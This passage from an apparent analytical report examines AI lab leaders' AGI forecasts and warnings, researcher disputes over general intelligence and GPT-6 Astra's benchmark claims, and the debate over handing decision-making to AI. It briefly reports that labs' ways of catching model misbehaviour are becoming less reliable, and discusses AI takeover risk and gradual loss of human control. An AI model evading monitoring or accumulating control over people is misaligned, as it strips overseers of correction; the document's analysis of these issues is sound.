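If all four steps are right, the likelihood ratio of such a statement is close to 1, so someone who thought there was a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 should still think so after hearing it. The argument gives no reason to lower that estimate to 2%, although people often use it that way. Ng doesn't make this mistake, because he has a separate argument about the technology, whose strength doesn't depend on who profits from fear. He compares AI with aircraft, which engineers made safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults.

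### Testing the premises

The claim that leaders gain investors is well supported. Safe Superintelligence reached a valuation of $32 billion without a product or any published research, so its investors can only have been paying for Ilya Sutskever's reputation and what they expected him to build. Seeking funding in this way also predates the current companies. Bender (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that John McCarthy coined the field's name in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth.

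The effect on recruitment is less clear. People who believe in AGI want to work where they think it will be built, but a company that repeatedly calls its work dangerous may lose people who take the danger seriously. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading labs of acting irresponsibly.

Regulation is the weakest part of the first premise, partly because the critics disagree about what companies want. Ng thinks companies use fear to get rules that hurt competitors. The AI Now Institute thinks AGI talk gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands", because the race seems to have a momentum of its own. A company could want both strict rules for free models and no rules for its own products. But if both new rules and no rules would confirm the theory, it needs evidence about particular laws and who lobbied for them.

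The mechanism Ng describes is real enough. If a law required $50 million of tests for each new model, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a university group could not release its model. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI start-ups, has accused some chief executives of wanting a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors".

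However, the alarm of 2026 has not obviously produced rules that the leading companies would like. President Trump called fears of extinction a "hoax". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, by contrast, proposed a bill that would ban the development of AI beyond human intelligence and halt research until the government had set up a new AI department. Gebru and Bender see the bill as proof that the companies' hype can mislead well-meaning politicians. They may be right, but the bill would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from building what they say they are building. Either the companies weren't using fear to win favourable rules, or they misjudged how frightened politicians would respond.

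The second premise, that people say what benefits them, is often true, but it applies to the critics too. Ng sells AI courses, and his students benefit from free models. Andreessen's start-ups would have to pay for compliance. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, called the warnings "cheap" and "made up", and Nvidia sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down. Bender has co-written a book whose Spanish title means "the AI con". A reader who dismissed every statement from someone with a financial interest would have to ignore almost everyone in the debate, including the people who make the argument from interest.

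A better test is whether leaders' forecasts change with their companies' fundraising. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that changes in AGI dates "often reflect funding cycles", and lists forecasts by several leaders, but doesn't compare them with the dates of funding rounds. If the claim is right, leaders should give earlier dates for AGI before their company raises money and later dates afterwards, and leaders who don't need outside investors should be more cautious.

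Demis Hassabis doesn't fit the second pattern. Google owns his company, so he doesn't have to persuade venture capitalists, yet he shortened his forecast for human-level AI. In December 2025 he said it was five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he said two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. AI agents improved a great deal between the two forecasts, which is the reason he gives for the change. He has to recruit and Google has shareholders to please, but both were already true in December 2025.

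### Lying, overconfidence and selection

Leaders can make self-serving forecasts without lying, although accusations of hype often imply dishonesty. Some are overconfident, because people with a fortune in shares easily believe whatever would make those shares more valuable. Others may not have been swayed by their interests at all. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found or join a company that is trying to build it than people who think it is a century away. These companies therefore fill up with people who already expected AGI soon before they had any reason to exaggerate.

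Selection alone can produce a large error. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, each makes an honest guess at how long AGI will take. The guesses average 20 years, which is also the true answer, and about two thirds of them lie between 14 and 26 years (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six years). If the 50 researchers with the shortest guesses go to work at AGI companies, they will expect AGI in 7.6 years on average. A reporter who interviews only those 50 will get a date more than 12 years too early, although nobody lied and the average guess of the whole group was right. The error would be smaller if some of the people who joined did so for the pay, and it would disappear if the 50 made short guesses because they knew something the others didn't.

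Expert surveys can have the same problem. Fisher and Severini note that people who answer questions about AGI dates probably already think AGI is worth discussing. In one influential set of surveys, only 31% of those asked replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised.

Lying, overconfidence and selection would leave different traces:

| Explanation | Private remarks | Writings from before the company existed | Staff opinion |
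|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | More doubtful than the public ones | Little sign of the belief | Many staff privately think the claims are false |
| Overconfidence | Match the public ones | More cautious, with confidence rising as the speaker's stake grows | Optimistic, especially among those with the most shares |
| Selection | Match the public ones | Already expect or fear AGI | Staff believed it before they joined, and more strongly than researchers elsewhere |

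Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of its founders' private emails public. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In September 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Altman that he and Greg Brockman feared a company structure that could give Musk sole control of AGI. Both emails suggest that the founders took AGI seriously even when they weren't addressing journalists or customers.

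The earlier email is weaker evidence. Altman wanted Musk's support, and Musk was well known for fearing AI, so Altman had a reason to sound worried. Musk's complaint accuses him of sounding worried for that reason. The later email is harder to explain as salesmanship, because Sutskever was challenging OpenAI's most important donor over who would control a technology that did not exist. He also worried that whoever won control might become a dictator, which is not a usual concern when founders quarrel over an ordinary company.

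Early statements are also evidence that lab leaders are not lying. Shane Legg began predicting AGI for about 2025 roughly a decade before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The AI Now Institute cites OpenAI's founding announcement as an example of promises and fears together promoting AI. The announcement says it is "hard to fathom" how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine the damage it could do. But OpenAI was then a non-profit with nothing to sell, although it did need donations.

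The best-known evidence about staff comes from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director. She told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that people in public and policy debates often treat AGI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy", while the companies' scientists and engineers pursue it as "an entirely serious goal" (as quoted by Fisher and Severini). Toner had lost her seat on OpenAI's board after voting to fire Altman, so she had little reason to flatter the company. However, her remark is only about what researchers are trying to build. It doesn't cover chief executives, or whether the researchers will succeed by a given date.

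Some employees are more alarmed than marketing would require. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger's and Coxon's views don't show what thousands of their colleagues think, but if lab leaders were lying about the danger, we would expect people like these two to be telling reporters that it was invented.

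Researchers elsewhere have been more doubtful about the companies' methods. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This gap could arise because people who believe in these methods are more likely to join the companies, or because people inside the companies have better information. The survey also predates most of the progress that has since surprised outsiders.

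The evidence doesn't rule out every kind of dishonesty. Mark Zuckerberg was more pessimistic about AI agents with his staff than in his op-eds, and Altman said OpenAI had "basically" built AGI, then withdrew the claim within days. Leaders evidently adjust their emphasis to suit the audience. But they seem to believe that AGI is possible and could come soon, and many of them believed it before it made them rich. The best explanation is selection, meaning that people who already believed this were more likely to become lab leaders. Overconfidence has probably also made their predicted dates earlier, but there is much less evidence about the size of that effect.

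### Why sincere people can still be wrong

Toner's testimony is good evidence against the claim that AGI is only a marketing ploy, but the scientists and engineers could still be mistaken.

Forecasters with no company to promote have also made bad mistakes, some by expecting too much growth and others by expecting too little. Fisher and Severini describe how, in the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams calculated from the growth of coal extraction that technological progress was accelerating according to a fixed law. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, fitted a levelling-off curve to the spread of the internet and concluded that use would settle at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92%.

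Gebru and Bender say that claims of an approaching superintelligence have no basis in sound science or engineering, and come from transhumanism, eugenics and hopes about the digital people of the future. Their argument doesn't depend on anyone lying either. Fisher and Severini give a milder history, in which many of today's expectations come from the "Singularity" movement of the 1980s and 1990s, whose members thought that accelerating technology would soon transform humanity beyond recognition. A belief's origins can explain why people held it before the evidence was good, but they don't show that it is false. For example, someone who predicted in 2005 that capable language models would be built would have been right even if their reasons were mystical.

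Gebru and Bender are more persuasive when they check particular claims. They report that cybersecurity experts blamed the Hugging Face attack mainly on OpenAI's failure to follow basic security practices. Mathematicians who were at first astonished by GPT-6 Astra's results later found them less original than they had seemed, and some accused OpenAI of plagiarism. Hundreds of mathematicians then signed a statement saying the technology sector has a strong commercial motive to exaggerate what its products can do.

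Such checks can also favour the companies. Two weeks after the essay appeared, OpenAI released its 722 mathematical papers, many with computer-checked proofs. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid whatever OpenAI's motives were for publishing it. It can't determine whether the idea was new or whose it was, so mathematicians still have to settle the complaint about credit.

### When warnings sell and when they hurt

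Self-interest explains warnings less easily than optimistic forecasts, since most companies don't advertise that their products could kill customers. Ng's answer, which is partly right, is that a dangerous product must be a powerful one. But a warning about AI usually implies both that a system is powerful and that people may not be able to control it. Investors will pay for power, but a bank or hospital won't want a system that its own maker can't control, so the effect on the company depends on what the warning is about.

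| Warning | How it can help the speaker's company | How it can hurt the company |
|---|---|---|
| China may build powerful AI first | Governments offer support and avoid strict rules | Export controls may close foreign markets |
| AI will replace many workers | Employers hear that the product can cut their wage bill | Workers and voters turn against the company |
| Criminals could use AI to break into computers | Demand for security tools rises, and free models look reckless | Officials may restrict the company's own model |
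| The company may be unable to monitor its own models | The models sound very advanced | Customers, insurers and regulators have reason to stay away |

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model was better than most security experts at finding flaws in software. This claim could serve both as a warning to governments and as an advertisement to companies with insecure software. Hassabis, whose company competes with Anthropic, called the model "a good warning shot across the bow" in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He had no commercial reason to make a rival's product sound more impressive, but he did want governments to pay more attention to AI.

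A leader may also profit from a warning through another company. Altman co-founded Worldcoin, which offers a way to prove one's identity online and has promised to help everyone take part in the economy "in the age of AI". Belsunces Gonçalves points out that Altman was therefore selling a remedy for dangers that his other company was helping to create. This is a conflict of interest, but it explains only warnings about fraud and economic disruption. It doesn't explain warnings that AI could kill everyone, because a digital identity wouldn't protect anyone from that.

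Speakers' interests explain the bottom row of the table least well. In "An Alien Mind", Jakub Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's main way of catching bad behaviour was becoming less reliable, and Anthropic's S-1 contains a similar passage. Both statements disclosed a fault in a product that customers were already using. Boasting about the model's abilities would have impressed investors at less risk.

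NDTV Profit reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist and UN adviser, has suggested that AI companies may have issued warnings partly to promote themselves before selling shares to the public. If that were the main reason, the warnings should have faded after the sale. But Dario Amodei published his second essay on slowing down 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and announced that the company was delaying its next model. This doesn't refute Hall, because Anthropic still has an interest in its share price, but the share sale can't be the whole explanation.

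The AI Now Institute argues that warnings about dangerous systems can also help the speaker by drawing attention to those systems, which encourages others to adopt them. It calls this a Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand's attempt to suppress a photograph of her house, which made the photograph famous. The argument is plausible for curious consumers, but the institute gives no figures for adoption before and after a warning.

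A remark can both help and hurt the leader who makes it, because different people hear it and its effects arrive at different times. A warning might attract an investor this month and lead to an unfavourable law next year. The leader probably can't predict the net result. If so, self-interest is a poor explanation for the warning, and the simpler explanation, that the leader is worried, becomes more likely.

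### What Hassabis said about his choice of words

People quote Hassabis more often than any other leader as having admitted to an ulterior motive. On 19 May 2026 he closed Google's developer conference by saying that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". A few hours later he told Semafor that he and his colleagues had debated the line "back and forth" beforehand, and that he had wanted to be "authentic" about his view of AGI.

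He then told Axios that he wanted governments, economists and the public to act with more urgency. "This is partly why I use some of the terms I used, yeah," he said, and he called them "a little bit provocative". He was explaining his choice of words. He attributed his forecast that AGI could arrive within four years or sooner to his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and he did not say in the interview that he chose his dates to influence policy.

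Some readers missed the distinction. *How to Read AGI Timeline Forecasts as Compliance and Investment Signals*, a guide for businesses from the technology company Tech Jack Solutions, claims he acknowledged that leaders' forecasts are "deliberate policy pressure instruments, not technical roadmaps", and advises readers to treat every such forecast as political communication. Tom's Guide wrote more carefully that he had meant some of his "urgent language" to encourage people to take AGI seriously.

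Still, Hassabis might pick dramatic dates, as well as dramatic words, to hurry governments along. This would matter less if he always exaggerated by the same amount. If he privately expected AGI in 2032 and always took two years off in public, he would say 2030. If he later said 2028, listeners could still learn that his private estimate had moved by two years. But if he took off more whenever a government was considering new rules, nobody could tell whether a new date reflected new evidence or a change in tactics. He told Axios that it was a good moment on safety "to kind of strike while the iron is hot", while the White House was considering an order that would require tests before companies released new models. So he had an opportunity to adjust his dates for tactical reasons, though there is no sign that he did.

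A speaker can create urgency without saying anything false by mentioning the early end of a range. The Axios (2026) newsletter version of the interview gives 2030 as Hassabis's central estimate and 2029 as a possibility. Both answers are honest, but "2029 is possible" will sound more urgent in a headline. In October he said two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029, and the Tom's Guide headline gave only 2028. Readers can better follow his views by comparing his central estimates over time and ignoring the earliest dates he mentions.

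His wish to influence governments also gives him a reason to be accurate. If he persuades ministers to prepare for AGI by 2029 and it doesn't arrive, they will be slower to listen the next time. This discourages wild exaggeration more than it discourages making a forecast a year too early.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about a technology can affect how that technology develops. Sociologists have studied this since at least the early 1990s. Harro van Lente found that a promise tends to become a requirement once others accept it. Engineers promise a result to get money and freedom to work on it, and then have to deliver. Their competitors start work too, because staying out now looks risky. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup et al., 2006) reviewed this research and concluded that expectations help create the alliances, investments and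 shared plans that a new technology needs. Moore's law is the usual example. Chip companies expected the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years and planned their research around that rate, which helped to sustain it.

A forecast could come true because people believed it. Suppose AGI needs $600 billion of research and companies are spending $60 billion a year, so it is ten years away. A leader forecasts five years, investors believe it and double the spending to $120 billion a year, and AGI arrives in five years. If everyone had ignored the forecast, AGI would have taken ten. But a forecast of one year would fail however many people believed it, because nobody could usefully spend $600 billion that fast. And if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, extra money may not bring it closer.

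OpenAI's history shows how the expectation that one company will build AGI can lead people to found a rival. Altman proposed a new organisation in a 2015 email because he thought Google might otherwise build AGI first, and Musk was particularly worried about Hassabis and DeepMind. Without DeepMind's open ambition to build AGI, Altman and Musk might not have founded OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic. Each new company made the others' forecasts more plausible by bringing more money and talent into the field.

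Governments have acted on such promises before, with less success. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at general advances in AI. The AI Now Institute says that hopes of new weapons and fear of Japanese competition, much like today's fear of China, drove the programme, which failed even by its own standards.

Vague promises may survive such failures better than exact ones. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), whom Belsunces Gonçalves cites, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that expectations recover differently after a disappointment. People can find a new purpose for a technology if it has many possible uses, but not if it was promised for only one. AGI has almost unlimited uses, so one missed deadline is unlikely to end investors' interest in it.

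Two recent papers apply these ideas to AGI, and both are better at describing beliefs than at measuring their effects. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, which describes itself as theoretical, shows from leaders' own statements that their dates and definitions vary widely. It also shows that large sums followed the promise of AGI, including a $10 billion partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023 and a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025. But ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users by 2025, so investors had a popular product to value as well as a promise. The paper's account of how hype spread in 2023 also wrongly places an open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after a Senate hearing. The letter came out in March and the hearing was in May.

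*Making AI Inevitable* offers better evidence for a narrower claim. Fisher and Severini compare what influential writers have said over several decades and show that they share assumptions about technological progress that nobody can test in a laboratory. One is that competition will force development to continue. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1993 that people would do anything to be the first to build superintelligent machines, because the advantage would be so great. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in such a future itself creates the pressure to be first. OpenAI's origins support this argument, but comparing texts can't show how much of today's spending comes from that belief and how much from ordinary demand for AI products.

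Making a forecast can also stop it from coming true. If Hassabis persuades governments to demand long safety tests, AGI may arrive later than he said. Anyone scoring his forecast would mark it wrong, even though he would have got the extra time he wanted to prepare. To judge it fairly, they would have to estimate when AGI would have arrived if he had said nothing.

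## What researchers disagree about when they dispute these statements

Lab leaders' remarks often start public arguments between researchers. Knowing what kind of disagreement they are having helps outsiders decide whom to believe. The researchers may use a word differently, hold different beliefs about today's systems, make different predictions, or disagree about what a company intends. Better measurements can settle a disagreement about facts, but not one about what a word should mean. Most arguments mix several of these disagreements, as four disputes between 2022 and 2026 show.

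### "Slightly conscious" networks

In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, posted on Twitter that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". He didn't say what he meant by conscious or offer any evidence. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London and DeepMind who has written about consciousness, replied that this might be true in the same sense that "a large field of wheat is slightly pasta". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, replied "Nope" and said consciousness would need a particular large-scale architecture that no existing network had.

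LeCun treated the post as a claim about the structure of networks, and thought it was false. Shanahan's joke was about the word "slightly". Wheat is an ingredient of pasta, but a field of wheat isn't even slightly pasta, however large it is. Likewise, a network might have some ingredients of a mind and no consciousness at all.

Researchers could not settle in 2022 whether AI models were conscious, and they still can't, because they have no agreed test for consciousness in machines. With people, they rely heavily on what the person reports. But a language model learns from text in which people describe their experiences, so it may well produce similar descriptions whether or not it has any experiences, which makes its reports little evidence either way.

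Sutskever's post said almost nothing about OpenAI's research. It referred to large networks in general, which Google and Meta also had, and he could have had the same thought whatever OpenAI was working on.

Some readers still took it as news about the company. Futurism put his job title in its headline, which made a philosophical speculation sound like a research finding. Sam Altman encouraged this reading by contrasting his chief scientist's open mind with the certainty of LeCun's "nope". He suggested that the difference explained a lot about the previous five years, and invited Meta's researchers to apply for jobs at OpenAI.

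Sutskever returned to the subject in a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*. He compared a chatbot to a Boltzmann brain, an imaginary mind that forms by chance and soon vanishes, and said something might be there while the network was running. He didn't need access to OpenAI's unreleased models to make that argument.

### Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025, shortly before he left Meta, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence did not exist and that the concept was "complete BS". Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

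LeCun objected to people using "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. He said that people only feel general, and that chess shows how limited they are because "we suck" at it. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three by each side) means considering about 1.8 billion sequences, more than human memory can hold. He added that computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

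Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would presumably have to do well at every possible problem. He accepted that no practical system can do that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem. According to the theorem, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others. For example, suppose a learner sees the answer to one yes-or-no question and has to guess the answer to a second. There are four possible pairs of answers, and any method will guess correctly in exactly two of them.

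Hassabis himself argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and some Turing machines can carry out any computation that any computer can. Brains and AI models are only approximate Turing machines because their memory is finite.

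LeCun answered on X that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He accepted that a person with an endless supply of pens and paper could in theory compute anything, but said the person would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. He also argued that brains can represent only a tiny share of all possible rules. His example used the roughly one million fibres of the optic nerve, but 52 yes-or-no inputs are enough to show the limit. They have 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion, possible combinations. A rule must give a yes-or-no answer for each combination, so specifying an arbitrary rule takes 4.5 quadrillion bits. If a brain stores 32 bits in each of 100 trillion connections, it holds only 3.2 quadrillion bits, which is too few to represent most of these rules.

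LeCun's arithmetic is right, but nearly all of the rules he counts are long lists of random answers that nobody would want to learn. Hassabis could accept the whole calculation and still say that people can learn an enormous range of useful things.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has a weakness too, because being an approximate Turing machine doesn't show that a system can learn. A home computer from 1980 is one, since it can run any program that fits in its memory, but somebody has to write the program. His better evidence was that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

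The two men were mostly answering different questions. LeCun compared human performance with the best possible performance on every possible problem, while Hassabis asked how many different things a person can learn at all. Someone who plays chess badly by a computer's standards can still learn law and carpentry.

LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about language models, but they disagreed less about when AGI would arrive than one might assume from the insults. LeCun called people who expected AGI in a year or two "completely delusional", but Hassabis was still saying five to ten years that month.

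### A replacement for AGI

In a 2026 paper, LeCun and colleagues at Columbia University, New York University and the start-up Distyl proposed dropping the term AGI (described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*). They argue that no common definition of AGI meets its own standards. A definition that requires true generality conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorem, and one limited to human abilities isn't general. They think OpenAI's and Hassabis's definitions are either impossible to measure or inconsistent.

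Their alternative is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can learn to exceed people "at anything important that we can do" and can also fill gaps in what people can do. They would judge a system mainly by how quickly it learns new tasks. Observers could measure that by giving a system and some people the same unfamiliar task and comparing how much practice each needs. But somebody would have to decide which tasks are important, and people who disagree about what "general" means might disagree about that too.

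The paper also takes a side on how to build such a system. It favours models that learn to represent how the world works, the approach LeCun's new company is pursuing, over models that generate one token after another. Errors in the latter, it argues, "diverge exponentially with prediction length". If a model has a probability e of making a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of getting through n steps is

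(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making none is 37% after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000. This assumes that the model can't notice and correct a mistake. Ryan Greenblatt's coding agents did months' worth of work in 2026 by testing their own programs and fixing whatever failed, so the assumption is wrong for tasks of that kind. It may hold better where the model has no way to check its work.

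### From Davos to the foothills

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and LeCun both said that current language models were not enough to reach human-level intelligence. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Hassabis said today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI and that it might take one or two more breakthroughs. Hassabis said the systems still could not learn from a few examples or learn continuously, and that they needed better long-term memory, reasoning and planning. LeCun went further and said that training language models would never lead to human-level intelligence.

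Hassabis and LeCun do disagree about the future, but more narrowly than the exchange in December suggested. Hassabis expected to add something to language models, while LeCun expected to need a completely different approach. If a successful system in 2030 combines a language model with a model of the physical world, each could say he was right.

By May, Hassabis's tone had changed much more than his dates. He spoke of the "foothills of the singularity" and said that AGI would be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed". At Davos he had given a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, and in May he thought it possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. At about the same time, LeCun suggested that language models weren't intelligent at all, because intelligence is what you use "when you don't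 know". Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, took a position between theirs. He said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

### Was GPT-6 Astra AGI?

If researchers raise their standard for AGI as models improve, a company can meet an old standard and still fail to convince them. This contributed to the dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra.

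OpenAI wrote that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning it scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer measure improvement. The test comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs problems that are easy for people and hard for AI. The test puts an AI system into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of the games. The best AI score in March 2026 had been about 0.5%.

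ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on 3 September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game and manages the model's memory.

| Harness | Score | What the score is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% | Comparing Astra with other models |
| Provider Adapter, with memory features that OpenAI designed | 99.9% | Judging what Astra can do with OpenAI's own tools |

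OpenAI's claim was true only of the higher score, 99.9%. A customer who uses Astra with OpenAI's tools may reasonably care more about that score. But the lower score, 62.7%, is the right one for comparing Astra with a rival's model, unless that model has had the same kind of help. Even the lower score was a very large improvement in six months.

ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Failing a test that most people pass clearly shows that a system lacks some ability, but a system that passes may still lack others. François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, suggested in 2024 that AGI would have arrived when nobody could devise new tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, near-perfect scores on one test don't show that AGI has arrived unless the test's designers have also tried and failed to write another of that kind.

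Gary Marcus also disputed the claim, according to a report on 7 September in the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*. He has long demanded that AGI be as flexible and reliable as people are. In 2022, in an open letter to Elon Musk, he listed five things he thought AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- follow the plot of a film and answer questions about it
- do the same for a novel
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
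- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs, from a description in ordinary language
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

Marcus offered to concede if AI passed three of the tests. AI has since made great progress on the mathematics and the code, and the two tests of comprehension look much easier than they did in 2022. Marcus could lose the bet before 2029 and still deny that the system was AGI, because it could pass three tests without being able to work in a kitchen.

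A score on unfamiliar games is also weak evidence that Astra met the standard in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to be highly autonomous and to outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's report on its research intern, published three days after Astra's release began, is more relevant. OpenAI's agents had often needed human help even with a day's work, which doesn't sound highly autonomous. OpenAI could reply that most jobs are easier to automate than AI research, but it would need evidence from those jobs.

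### Does Anthropic plan to hand power to AI?

The November 2026 argument about intentions began in October, when Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that there was a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines would replace people as the driving force behind society. He said that people accepted this because they thought it was inevitable rather than because they agreed it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI published an essay based on the lecture, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

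In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quoted an unnamed employee of a big AI lab who expected a superintelligence, with luck a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he saw no other option and was more afraid that everyone might die.

On 25 November Axios turned the discussion towards Anthropic. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources and reported a common view inside the company that people should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent systems. Its supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. The headline, however, was about surrendering "human free will", a far stronger claim.

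Mills supported the report with several of Dario Amodei's earlier remarks, which don't all say the same kind of thing:

| Occasion | What Amodei said | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, November 2024 | AI systems will lead research groups and "they'll be ordering humans" or other AI systems around | Forecast |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people | One possible future |
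| *The New York Times*, February 2026 | In "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over" | Preference about certain decisions |
| CBS, February 2026 | Fully autonomous weapons may be necessary if adversaries deploy them first | Conditional policy |

He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The remark about distributing resources comes closest of the four to giving AI political power, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered it as only one possibility, and suggested that the AI systems' judgements could come from human values.

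Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote the slide. In it he asked what the company's vision of a better world was for 5, 10 or 15 years ahead. The phrase about a god in a box was in brackets, and it could be a serious answer or a joke. The slide shows that the idea was familiar at Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of a plan and even weaker evidence of what Amodei believes.

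Amodei replied the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces in full. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always claimed it makes better and faster decisions than democracy, but that even if they were right, people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He thought the same argument applied to government by AI.

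Amodei distinguished governing from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. His view of automating these tasks was "mixed". Automation could save many lives, but it could also put people out of work, and Anthropic didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. So he firmly rejected the claim in Axios's headline, but partly accepted the weaker one about "some decision-making power".

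This distinction is harder to maintain as the tasks get larger. Suppose an AI system drafts a government's budget, and ministers approve it every year because their own changes always make it worse. The ministers still have the legal power to decide but little practical control. They would have reached this point by letting AI do one more task at a time, without anyone deciding to hand over the government. Anthropic's own work raises the same question. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and the company told investors that each new Claude model accelerates the development of the next. Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on this process but didn't say where they should be.

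Obsolete argues that Amodei's commitment to democracy comes too late. No public voted to build a technology that Amodei describes as a general substitute for human labour, and he offers people a say only in how companies use it. When CBS asked him in September whether he would give the technology to the government, he suggested "some kind of joint governance" by democratic countries, which would take years to arrange. He thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If he is right about both, the technology will come before the institutions meant to govern it. Amodei could answer that a company can't hold a referendum and that he has asked for binding laws, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic should keep building in the meantime.

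Rival leaders also presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all human control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused some chief executives of "vibes-based" positioning, in which they repeat slogans about human agency without making their products any different.

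He had a point, since OpenAI and Meta also sell systems that do more and more work on their own. Five days later, Altman and Greg Brockman went further than a slogan and proposed voluntary limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They reasoned that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Their proposal differs in substance from Amodei's reply, which concentrated on who governs AI and which tasks it does. Despite this proposal, OpenAI was still trying to build an automated AI researcher.

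### The view that there is no plan

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that both sides credit the companies with too much foresight. He confirms that Amodei's reply matches what Amodei has said publicly before, and says that the "top AI executives" in the Axios story mostly represented a position that often comes from OpenAI. But he doesn't think Amodei has explained how people would stay in control. "The Plan is No Plan", he writes, by which he means that most AI companies know nobody wants a handover, have nothing better to offer, and hope that they and their wiser AI systems will work something out.

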